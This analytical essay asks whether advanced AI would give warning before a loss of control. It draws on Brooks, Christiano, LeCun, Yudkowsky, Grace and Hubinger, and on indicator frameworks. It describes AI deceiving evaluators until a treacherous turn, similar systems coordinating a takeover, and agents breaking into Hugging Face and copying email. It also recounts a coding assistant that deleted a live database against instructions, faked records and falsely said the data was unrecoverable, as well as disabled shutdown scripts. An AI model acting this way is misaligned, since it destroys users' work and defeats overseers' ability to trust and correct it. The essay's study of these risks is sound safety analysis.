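Brooks had faced this difficulty three years earlier, in an article reprinted as Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He cited a review of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that people were just guessing. He still called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review, replied that the review supported uncertainty in both directions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which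 Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes his reply with approval in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

### What people would see

Christiano ties his version of the claim to world output, a published statistic. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, any growing economy that doubled in one year would meet the test, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

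World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The table shows two hypothetical economies that both start with an output of 100.

| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
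| 2 | 15% | 127 | 4% | 107 |
| 3 | 20% | 152 | 5% | 112 |
| 4 | 35% | 205 | 6% | 119 |
| 5 | 100% | 410 | 100% | 238 |

In the slow case, output has doubled by the end of year 4, before the extraordinary fifth year. In the fast case, it has grown by only 19%, and year 5 comes with almost no warning. Christiano expects something closer to the slow case because he thinks "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might push growth to 50% a year, and the later ones, years afterward, to 100%. AI would therefore be obviously transforming the world well before it could destroy humanity, and policymakers would have weaker systems to learn from. In 2026, Christiano described the Hugging Face break-in as a takeover attempt without the main escalations, a description that fits this expectation fairly well.

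However, world output may be a poor place to look for a warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. Suppose that AI produces 0.1% of world output, that this part triples every year, and that everything else grows by 3% a year. Annual growth in total output over the first seven years would then be about 3%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 16%, 37% and 78%. A finance minister who watched only total output would see little to worry about for the first three or four years, but measuring the AI part directly would reveal the pattern almost at once.

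Economic output is also the wrong measure for some dangers. An agent with access to a power company's controls could cause a national emergency while AI still accounted for a tiny share of output. Christiano's definition covers whether the world as a whole would have noticed that AI mattered, but not whether anyone would notice a problem with a particular system.

Boing Boing offers climate change as a counterexample to Brooks on similar grounds. Much of the change happened out of sight, and the public paid attention only when the effects were everywhere and severe. The comparison is a little unfair, because scientists had been measuring the warming and warning about it for decades, though this did not produce a response.

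People may also watch for the wrong thing. In his 2014 article, Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of the humans it meant to harm. He used the Roomba to illustrate how far off that was. It steers around furniture and circles over dirty patches, but it treats a person as one more obstacle and has no concept of a house. His 2017 essay likewise ranks a list of lesser machines partly by how hostile they are to people. Someone who expected machines to appear in that order would not worry as long as AI systems stayed polite.

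MIRI replied in 2015 that the people Brooks was criticising were worried about a system that becomes very good at planning, and had never argued that a machine would acquire a will and turn against its makers. Such a system carries out whatever actions its planning favours, and if its goal leaves out something people care about, it may treat people as resources or competition. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The system might also protect itself and gather resources, because both would help with almost any task.

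Russell explained part of the danger with a fact about optimisation. When a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it can adjust, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the goal gives it no reason to leave them where people want them. If the accounts department told the invoice agent to pay every bill by its due date and said nothing about the bank balance, a very capable agent might empty the account and borrow more. It would do so without any resentment or bad temper that could have served as a warning.

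The reply undermines Brooks's reassurance more than it undermines the claim that there would be signs. Planning ability can improve gradually, and a system with a badly specified goal would presumably make small versions of the mistake before large ones. An agent that overdraws an account by £200 gives its owner a reason for concern. If MIRI is right, the public should watch for useful systems that ignore unstated limits, which are less dramatic than an ill-tempered robot and may be easier to overlook.

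### Releasing models in stages

Brooks and Christiano forecast gradual change, while OpenAI treated it as something a company could bring about. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, the company argued that releasing a succession of increasingly powerful systems was better than a sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI generally smarter than humans. Each release would let people try the technology and let governments understand it and write rules, while the economy adapted. OpenAI would also learn how its systems behaved outside the laboratory. It said it would change course if the risks of release outweighed the benefits.

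The best evidence for the argument is the reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. No research paper had drawn nearly as much public attention, though software developers had been able to use much of the underlying ability for some time.

Releasing models in stages has two weaknesses as a source of warning. The public learns nothing directly about models that a company keeps internal. Releases also push competitors to release something better, which can shorten the time to react that staged release was meant to lengthen. OpenAI's document acknowledged that deployment could accelerate an unsafe race. Frequent releases make progress more visible but may leave less time to react to each step.

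### Whether people would have time to respond

Brooks puts the case for time most strongly. In the summer of 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse four different processes:

- Research takes ten to twenty years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. The line from the first computational model of a neuron in 1943 to today's language models took about eighty years.
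- Hype can spread in months. By Brooks's account, no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find one with an AI advertisement for anything else.
- Large-scale use of a well-engineered product typically takes twenty years or more, even for software.
- Reshaping the world economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

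Brooks accepts that copying software costs nothing, but businesses still have to change how they work, and some prefer to wait and see how others get on. The free operating system Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Physical machines take longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987, and in 2026 the leading American operator, Waymo, had permission for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He doesn't conclude that the effects will be small. In the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he discussed the futurist Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

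The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which factory owners took decades to exploit because they had to redesign their buildings and work around it. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but organisations adopt them only as fast as people and rules can change, and especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In response to the fear that a system might pursue a badly specified goal, they argue that it would have to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone let it make important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage.

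If they are right, the manager who caught the invoice agent splitting a £5,000 bill would withdraw its login long before anyone put it in charge of the company's investments. Careful organisations treat new employees this way, and it is the most plausible way for ordinary use to provide warning. But it depends on people increasing an agent's permissions in step with its record, and a manager who is short of staff may grant every permission on the first day.

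The long time scales are a better guide to jobs and economic growth than to accidents. Millions of firms must change how they work before AI can reshape an economy, but a serious unauthorised act needs only one capable agent with access to something important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test at OpenAI, so no customer had to adopt them first. Slow adoption still limits the damage such an agent can do, because it can reach fewer essential systems.

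LeCun expects people to use the time to correct mistakes. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers will put guardrails into AI systems and fix the ones that turn out to be wrong. He compared this to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable by refining the design over decades, without first discovering a general principle of turbojet safety. He said it was ridiculous to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

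The turbojet analogy works if early failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. In aviation, the lessons were clear partly because regulators certified engines and independent investigators examined crashes. A failed turbine blade also leaves fragments that an engineer can measure, and turbine blades do not perform differently because someone is testing them.

LeCun adds that other developers would have good AI systems, which would act as "smart AI police" against a bad one. If a hostile government built an AI to manipulate voters, it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, much as junk email has to get past a filter. This works only if the defenders are about as capable as the attacker. LeCun thinks they will be, because breakthroughs spread fast: engineers change jobs, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. He said that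 others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, within three months. In some emergencies, though, an attacker could do a great deal in three months if its developer had kept the underlying model to itself.

LeCun's argument also concerns a kind of AI that did not yet exist. He hoped for "objective-driven" systems, which would choose their actions by pursuing a goal within built-in limits. He accepted the objection that language models are not controllable, and had also said that they "certainly can't plan". But the agents that companies now sell run on language models, and the Hugging Face break-in took a fair amount of planning by any ordinary standard. An ability that LeCun expected to arrive along with better control therefore appears to have arrived without it.

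The holders of the position agree most about gradual growth and least about time.

| | Gradual? | Visible? | Time to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Yes | Yes, people would live with the lesser machines | Yes, decades |
| LeCun | Yes | Largely assumed, since research spreads quickly | Yes, for repeated correction, with help from other AI |
| Christiano | Probably | Yes, including in world output | A few years |
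| OpenAI in 2023 | A goal of company policy | Yes, for released models | That is the purpose of the policy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, in use, though methods may improve quickly | Yes, as systems prove themselves in minor roles | Yes, probably decades |

### Gradual does not mean slow

Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. In the invented example above, annual economic growth rises from 10% to 100% in five years. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate on the scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

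Scott Alexander illustrates the point with Everest in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The mountain's face is continuous, with each point only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. These figures come from a model with many uncertain inputs. They describe what AI could do rather than what firms would use it for, so they are compatible with Brooks's fifty years.

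Even three years can be enough if the response starts early. Suppose a serious act comes at the end of Davidson's three years, counted from the month in which AI could do 20% of jobs, and the response is the hypothetical law and inspectorate that took 16 months. Then W = 36 − K − 16 = 20 − K. Officials who were convinced in the first year would finish at least eight months before the act, while officials who were still debating the evidence after 20 months would finish too late.

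The disagreement over speed affects what people should do now. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, the essay that opened his 2017 series, Brooks objected to regulating AI to prevent dangers he regarded as imaginary, and thought that people who use AI maliciously deserved more attention. With decades of notice, waiting has an advantage, because rules written later can draw on experience with actual machines, but with only a few years of notice, most of that experience will come too late.

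MIRI's 2015 reply raises an objection that holds even if Brooks is right about the decades. In most fields, safety lags behind ability because engineers have little reason to secure something until they know that it works. Learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away. In the formula, people would know today, the serious act could come in year 200, and the response would take 250 years, so W = 200 − 0 − 250 = −50 years. Two centuries of notice would not be enough unless people found a way to shorten the response or delay the technology. Christiano, whose estimate was much shorter, similarly warned that people could easily "drop the ball" in those few years unless they had prepared in advance.

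## The case that no clear notice would come

Christiano expected a few years of obvious change before AI became powerful enough to be catastrophic. Those years help only if people recognise the signs and act on them, and several writers on AI risk doubt that they would, for four separate reasons. People hesitate to react to an ambiguous danger until others react. A capable system with harmful aims would have reason to hide them. Systems built in the same way would probably fail in the same way, perhaps all at once. And when weak systems misbehave, they look too clumsy to frighten anyone. None of these arguments depends on a sudden jump in ability, so someone could accept all four and still agree with Brooks that AI improves in stages.

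### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire, and varied who else was there.

| People in the room | What happened |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of the students reported it |
| Three students, none of them actors | Someone reacted in three groups out of eight |

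A student alone had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke. If three students had each decided independently with that same chance, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Yet in five of the eight groups no one reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on fire alarms around this result. In his explanation, nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm lets people walk out without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too. It has this effect even though Yudkowsky thought it was weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire.

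He thought people were reacting to AI as the students had reacted to the smoke, telling themselves they were too uncertain to act when they were really afraid of looking foolish. As a test, he suggested imagining that everyone on Earth agreed there was a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, even though the probability was the same, uncertainty about the date was not the reason for hesitating.

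Yudkowsky expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people can always argue about what a new achievement means. Computers' first impressive achievements tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which mainly showed that a computer could play superb chess without it. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo more worrying because its methods were more general, but he admitted that nobody could prove it meant AGI was ten years away.

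He also argued that experts are often surprised shortly before a breakthrough. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one at the University of Chicago. Fermi knew by the last few months that it would work, but people outside the project did not, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima. With AI, K, the month in which those who can respond find out, may likewise fall very late for everyone except the builders, leaving little usable warning.

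At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named using a robot to put away dishes without breaking any, and scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. Within months, a new method had scored about 70% on the schemas, which was probably closer to 80% than the researcher who made that prediction had expected.

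Survey forecasts were no firmer. In a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other respondents, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real model of progress. But the first group had just given dates for several particular jobs, and may instead have put full automation later to stay consistent. Either way, a forecast that shifts by 77 years depending on the wording and order of the questions is little use as a warning.

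Yudkowsky expected the uncertainty to last almost until the end, because after each breakthrough nobody would know how many more they needed. Similarly, someone who rolls a die until a six comes up should expect to need six more rolls on average at every point, including just before the six.

Suppose a serious act by an AI system has a constant 1-in-60 chance of happening each month, so the expected wait is always five years. If preparing a response takes 16 months, the chance that the act comes first is 1 − (59/60)¹⁶, or about 24%. If officials first spend a year waiting for a clearer sign, the chance rises to 1 − (59/60)²⁸, or about 38%. If nothing happens during that year, the expected wait is still five years, and officials have learned nothing that would make the decision easier.

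The example assumes that the monthly chance stays constant. If researchers can measure it rising, they learn something from a year of waiting, which is what people who trust gradual progress are counting on.

Yudkowsky chose cases that suit his argument, and two surprised inventors do not show how often inventors are surprised. His forecast that opinion would barely change has also been only moderately accurate. In 2017, he listed signs that leading researchers said would persuade them. One was an AI system that seemed clever in conversation, which he treated as much the same as already having AGI. ChatGPT seemed clever in conversation to many people in 2022, but they kept arguing about what that meant, as he would have predicted.

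Yudkowsky had also expected that people would feel free to say AGI might be ten years off only very shortly before it arrived. By March 2024, LeCun, a prominent sceptic, was arguing that AGI was at least a decade away. Either AGI was already close, or it became respectable to talk about it sooner than Yudkowsky expected.

The Hugging Face break-in seems to be an ambiguous warning sign, since people who define loss of control differently can disagree about whether it qualifies.

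### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), who ran the 2017 survey with colleagues, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She tentatively accepted that people play down danger when others are watching, but did not think they needed an alarm to overcome this.

Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, so it is little better than an anecdote. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly once a person in a vest told them to. Grace thinks alarms help mostly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, or giving a cautious person something objective to point to. An institution behind the alarm may also have decided in advance when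 everyone must leave.

She also doubts that embarrassment explains the 1968 result. Students who had stayed told the researchers they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. People can be wrong about their own motives, but an earlier experiment by the same psychologists is stronger evidence. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like an epileptic fit. Those who thought other people could hear it too were less likely to help. Those other people could not see what they did, so embarrassment cannot be the whole explanation.

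A group that reacts less than an individual may be responding reasonably, because three people who each doubt that the smoke means fire have more evidence between them than one person has. The groups in the experiment were also right, in a sense, because there was no fire.

According to Grace, people usually respond to danger gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. Larger worries have grown in a similar way. A few scientists' concern about the ozone layer led to a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and some countries then banned certain uses of the chemicals responsible. A few biologists' concern about experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) grew into the Asilomar conference on its risks. She knew of no single event that suddenly made either worry respectable.

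Grace has the stronger argument about alarms, since people do act on some dangers without one. But gradual discussion can still be too slow. She wrote in a footnote that she was more worried about AI than average, and suspected that by the time everyone agreed to act, it would be too late. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about the outcome than about what to do. Yudkowsky told people to act on the warning signs they could already see. Grace thought they should also try to create an alarm, by choosing measurable signs and getting authorities to agree beforehand on how to respond.

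Yudkowsky's argument would be much weaker if concern rose in step with the evidence among people who had something to lose by speaking up. Most Americans support a ban on AI smarter than humans, which suggests that embarrassment does not stop the public from voicing concern. This is weaker evidence about researchers and officials, whose colleagues are more likely to judge them for speaking up.

### Good behaviour as weak evidence

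Yudkowsky's argument involves visible warning signs, but in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a case, the "treacherous turn," in which there might be none. An AI system with aims of its own would behave well while it was weak, because its developers would otherwise change it or switch it off. Once it was strong enough to succeed, it would act on its aims without warning.

Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how ordinary training could produce an AI that deceives its developers. Its imaginary AI, Alex, knows that it is a machine-learning model and understands how its developers think and train it. While humans are in control, Alex earns the most reward by appearing safe at all times. Because humans make systematic errors of judgement, it sometimes earns more by deceiving them than by being honest. Training meant to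 make Alex safe would then also teach it to look safe.

Such a system could change its behaviour abruptly even if its ability grew smoothly. Suppose it values success at 100, getting caught at 0, and continued good behaviour at 40, because good behaviour keeps later opportunities open. It gains by acting only if its chance of success is above 40%. As its ability improves, that chance might rise from 1% to 10% to 39% over several years without any change in what it does, and then it acts when the chance reaches 41%. Someone could have seen the danger growing by tracking its ability, but not by tracking its behaviour.

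Good behaviour may be poor evidence of safety, because a system with harmful aims may be skilful enough to hide them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a system has harmful aims, and that a harmless system passes their tests 99% of the time. If a system with harmful aims would hide them badly and pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the evaluators' estimate from 20% to about 2.5%. If it would hide them well enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

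Critics sometimes object that no evidence could count against this reasoning, because it treats bad behaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a sign of concealment. This is partly answered by the calculation, in which each pass lowers the estimate a little. Evaluators can also look for evidence that a skilful deceiver would find harder to fake, by comparing how a system behaves when it seems to know it is being tested with how it behaves when it does not, or by examining its internal workings. If they found no sign of deception with these methods, and had used the same methods to catch deceptive systems that researchers built on purpose, the treacherous turn would look much less likely. However, the behavioural comparison is getting harder to make as models become better at telling tests from real use.

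The argument assumes that the system has aims that last beyond its current task, understands that people are watching it, judges its chances of success well, and keeps up the pretense in every conversation and every copy. The 2026 agents appear to lack at least some of these qualities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait until nobody could stop them, and they did not seek full control. The agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email left the scripts where investigators could read them.

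Someone who believes in the treacherous turn can reply that these agents were too short-sighted to carry one out and that better ones would be more careful. That is reasonable, but it also means a system can be dangerous enough to break into a company while still being bad at hiding. If this stage lasts several years, there will be plenty of warnings before any system is capable of a treacherous turn, but if it lasts only a few months, there may be just one or two, and people may misread them.

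### Systems that fail together

A system that is hiding its aims has less reason to wait if it expects its developer to replace it soon. In the invented example, suppose imminent replacement lowers the value of good behaviour from 40 to 5. The system then gains by acting whenever its chance of success is above 5%. Most attempts at such low odds will fail where people can see them, which would give useful warning. Competition between AI systems with different aims could have the same effect, since each might have to act before another did.

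In the online post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave reasons to think that warnings would be rare. He expected the first advanced AI systems to be very similar to one another. Training such a system would cost far more than running it, so its developer would run many copies, and most other organisations would buy access instead of training their own. Rivals who did train their own would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, which could inherit its faults.

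If Hubinger is right, the systems in use will probably be either all aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended, or all misaligned. A misaligned system would then have little reason to fear replacement, because its successor would probably want much the same thing, and it would not need to hurry to get ahead of rivals. All the systems could wait for the best moment and then act at once, in a way that people could not undo. He therefore expected that, by default, there would be no warning shot for deception.

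One commenter objected that similar designs do not guarantee similar aims. Companies fine-tune a general model for particular jobs by training it further on specialised data, which could change its aims as well as its skills. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly tells it which task to do. The commenter also pointed out that humans are built very much alike but often fail to cooperate.

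Another commenter defended Hubinger with a comparison to fighter planes. Almost all First World War fighters were slow, cloth-covered biplanes, while the main Second World War fighters on both sides were metal-skinned monoplanes. Competitors who copy whatever works tend to end up with similar machines. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since it developed two very different atomic bombs in parallel and both worked. The choice of comparison also matters a lot, because fighter planes of one period look alike but vehicles in general do not.

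The critic thought that a takeover without warning would require a discontinuity, in which AI systems as a group went from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a successful takeover, with nothing in between. Hubinger's defender answered by separating three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. Each could improve gradually. But if systems could deceive people and judge their chances before they were able to take over, they would know to avoid attempts that would fail, so their first attempt would succeed.

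He compared this to a mutiny. A ship's captain may suspect that the crew are planning one, but the mutineers will say nothing until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough, and they all know that the others feel the same way. These conditions can change a little every day, and the captain may still hear nothing until the mutiny happens.

The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but doubted that much followed from this about warnings in general. People often deceive one another over things much smaller than a takeover, and AI systems probably would too. An AI system might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The defender replied that the executive would then shut it down, so a careful system would avoid such tricks unless it could keep what it gained.

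To settle how far they really disagreed, the defender proposed putting probabilities on warnings of different sizes. The critic gave these:

| Size of warning | Example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, mostly a loss of trust | An assistant falsely claims that it cannot use a scheduling website | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | A system in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
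| Major, huge news | A system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | A system tries to release a pandemic that would kill everyone, and fails | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, and the critic described the last figure as little more than a refusal to rule something out. They also assume that AI ability does not increase suddenly, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems capable of such damage do a significant amount of the world's work.

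The two sides agreed more than they had first seemed to. Both expected a great deal of evidence that AI systems can misbehave, and the defender also thought small incidents plausible. Their disagreement had shifted from how AI systems would behave to how people would respond to incidents short of a failed takeover. The critic thought some of these would make people much more careful, while the defender expected only a moderate increase in caution.

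The Hugging Face break-in falls between the critic's moderate and major warnings, so it is the kind of event that *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* gave its critic reason to expect. It counts less clearly against Hubinger, because he reserved "warning shot" for obvious real-world harm by a deployed model, and OpenAI was still testing these agents. His prediction was also specifically about deception. A better test of his view would be to give the same opportunity for misconduct to models from several developers and to successive models from one developer. If some misbehaved and others did not, systems would be less alike than he expected, and the honest ones might help to expose the rest.

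### Attempts that look amateurish

Even if weak systems do try things and fail, people may not treat the failures as warnings. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened to kill some users or report them to the police. It couldn't do either, so people found the threats hilarious, set them to music and joked about them. Microsoft treated the problem as a bug to patch.

Some writers on AI risk concluded from this that the system behind a warning shot will usually look incompetent, because a warning shot by definition does no great harm. People who are already worried see a narrow escape, while others see proof that the danger was exaggerated. A promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot may therefore mean little, since the person making it may count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them.

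In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems may show no unmistakably alarming behaviour while they are still too weak to be dangerous. An AI system that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they write, does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as our primate ancestors did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon when they were a tenth of the way to becoming human. Each step in AI progress also becomes old news before the next, a pattern they connect with the Lemoine effect.

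Yudkowsky and Soares think a weaker system would almost certainly be the cause of any clear disaster, because a superintelligent one would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. The public might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could respond that the real danger was the terrorist, and that they must quickly build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they could say that it had been too stupid to notice and that the answer was a smarter one. Both responses would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

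People may not even realize that AI was responsible. Campaigners for a pause in AI development have imagined an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and lets several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and some families might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. In a case like this, K comes late even though the deaths are public from the first day, because nobody who could respond knows that an AI system caused them.

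Engineers may also find it hard to learn from the failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA concluded that it had probably started at a silver-plated wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA changed its methods, and six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with AI developers, who usually respond to unwanted behaviour by training the model until it becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. Its main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after reports had linked it to cases of psychosis and suicide.

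This is a good reply to LeCun's turbojet comparison, because that comparison depends on engineers being able to learn from small failures. The reply may be weaker for systems that keep records of what they do. Researchers who cannot explain why a model acted can still read the commands it ran, find the hole in the sandbox and close it. That protects against another agent using the same hole, though a more capable agent may find a different one.

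The argument that people will learn the wrong lesson is easier to test than the others, because it predicts what they will say after an incident. The response to the Hugging Face break-in does not fit that prediction very well. The UN's scientific panel said that halting the 2026 agents gave no assurance about more capable ones, which is the lesson Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to miss. Christiano drew a similar lesson when he compared the break-in to an attempted takeover. But neither the panel nor Christiano decides what companies build next, and an accurate diagnosis may change nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened with laboratory safety after COVID.

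They allow that a warning shot could be useful, but only if people in many governments had prepared for it. They note that members of the US government who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks as an excuse, although Iraq had little to do with them. Prepared politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence.

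## The case that warning has to be organised

A town gets no warning of a flood from its river unless somebody has put a gauge in the water, marked the height at which people should leave, and arranged for someone to read the gauge at night. Some researchers and officials think about AI in the same way. They think warning is possible, but they do not trust gradual progress to provide it by itself. Grace's suggestion that people create an alarm is one version of this view. In the formula W = A − K − R, looking for signs makes K earlier, and settling the response beforehand makes R smaller.

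### Acting early or waiting

The evidence dilemma arises because AI abilities can change in months, while evidence about their dangers takes longer to collect. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which introduced the term, warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, but also that after a sudden leap in ability it might be too late to reduce the risk at all. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues are more critical of acting early, warning that hasty measures can be harmful as well as ineffective.

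The experts finished writing the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before they published it in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking people to read the risk assessments with those results in mind.

The experts thought early warning systems might ease the dilemma, and described two kinds. In one, new evidence of danger triggers a particular safeguard. In the other, a developer must produce evidence of safety before it releases a model. The choice matters most when evidence is scarce, because a developer that has no evidence either way can go ahead under the first system but has to wait under the second.

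An invented example shows when a trigger is worth having. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious act that would cost society 100 units. (The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority.) A strict rule would prevent the act but cost 4 units. A government could instead spend 0.5 units preparing the rule and impose it only if an agreed sign appeared. Suppose the sign appears early enough in 80% of cases where a serious act is coming, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm when no act is coming.

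| Policy | Preparation | Expected cost of the rule | Expected cost of the act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Impose the rule now | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Impose it on a sign that precedes 80% of acts | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.04 |
| Impose it on a sign that precedes 20% of acts | 0.5 | 0.42 | 4 | 4.92 |

With these numbers, the trigger beats an immediate rule only if the sign comes before more than about 40% of serious acts. Someone who expects a treacherous turn will think that figure optimistic and prefer the immediate rule, while someone who expects a long period of clumsy misbehaviour will prefer the trigger.

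### What to watch for

Intelligence agencies call their version of this method "indications and warning". During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps an enemy would probably take before an attack, such as massing troops, and watched for them. The Institute for Security and Technology adapted the method to AI after four closed-door meetings in 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. The table lists its seven indicators, each with an example of what an observer might see.

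| Indicator | What the AI system does | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues its own aims while appearing to comply | Missing or invented explanations of its reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Good conduct with most users and bad conduct with the easily influenced |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through lies or omissions | Different answers in tests and in real use |
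| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | A disabled shutdown script |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access or tools beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections or requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an aim that only resembled the right one in training | Success at the stated task by harmful means |
| Drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour | Unlogged changes to the model |

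Under the institute's framework, an analyst matches a documented case to one or more indicators, which are not scored individually, then considers where it happened, how often similar things have happened, and how many indicators appeared together. An isolated incident in a deployed product puts the risk at level 2 on the institute's scale. Two indicators in the same system can raise it to level 3. Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators, strategic concealment or measurable harm. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's designers, said that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening.

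These criteria can conflict. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The institute matches this case to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The combination of three indicators, concealment and real harm suggests level 4. But it was a single incident, which suggests level 2, and people contained it quickly, which keeps it below level 4 under Verma's test. The institute takes no position on the current level of risk.

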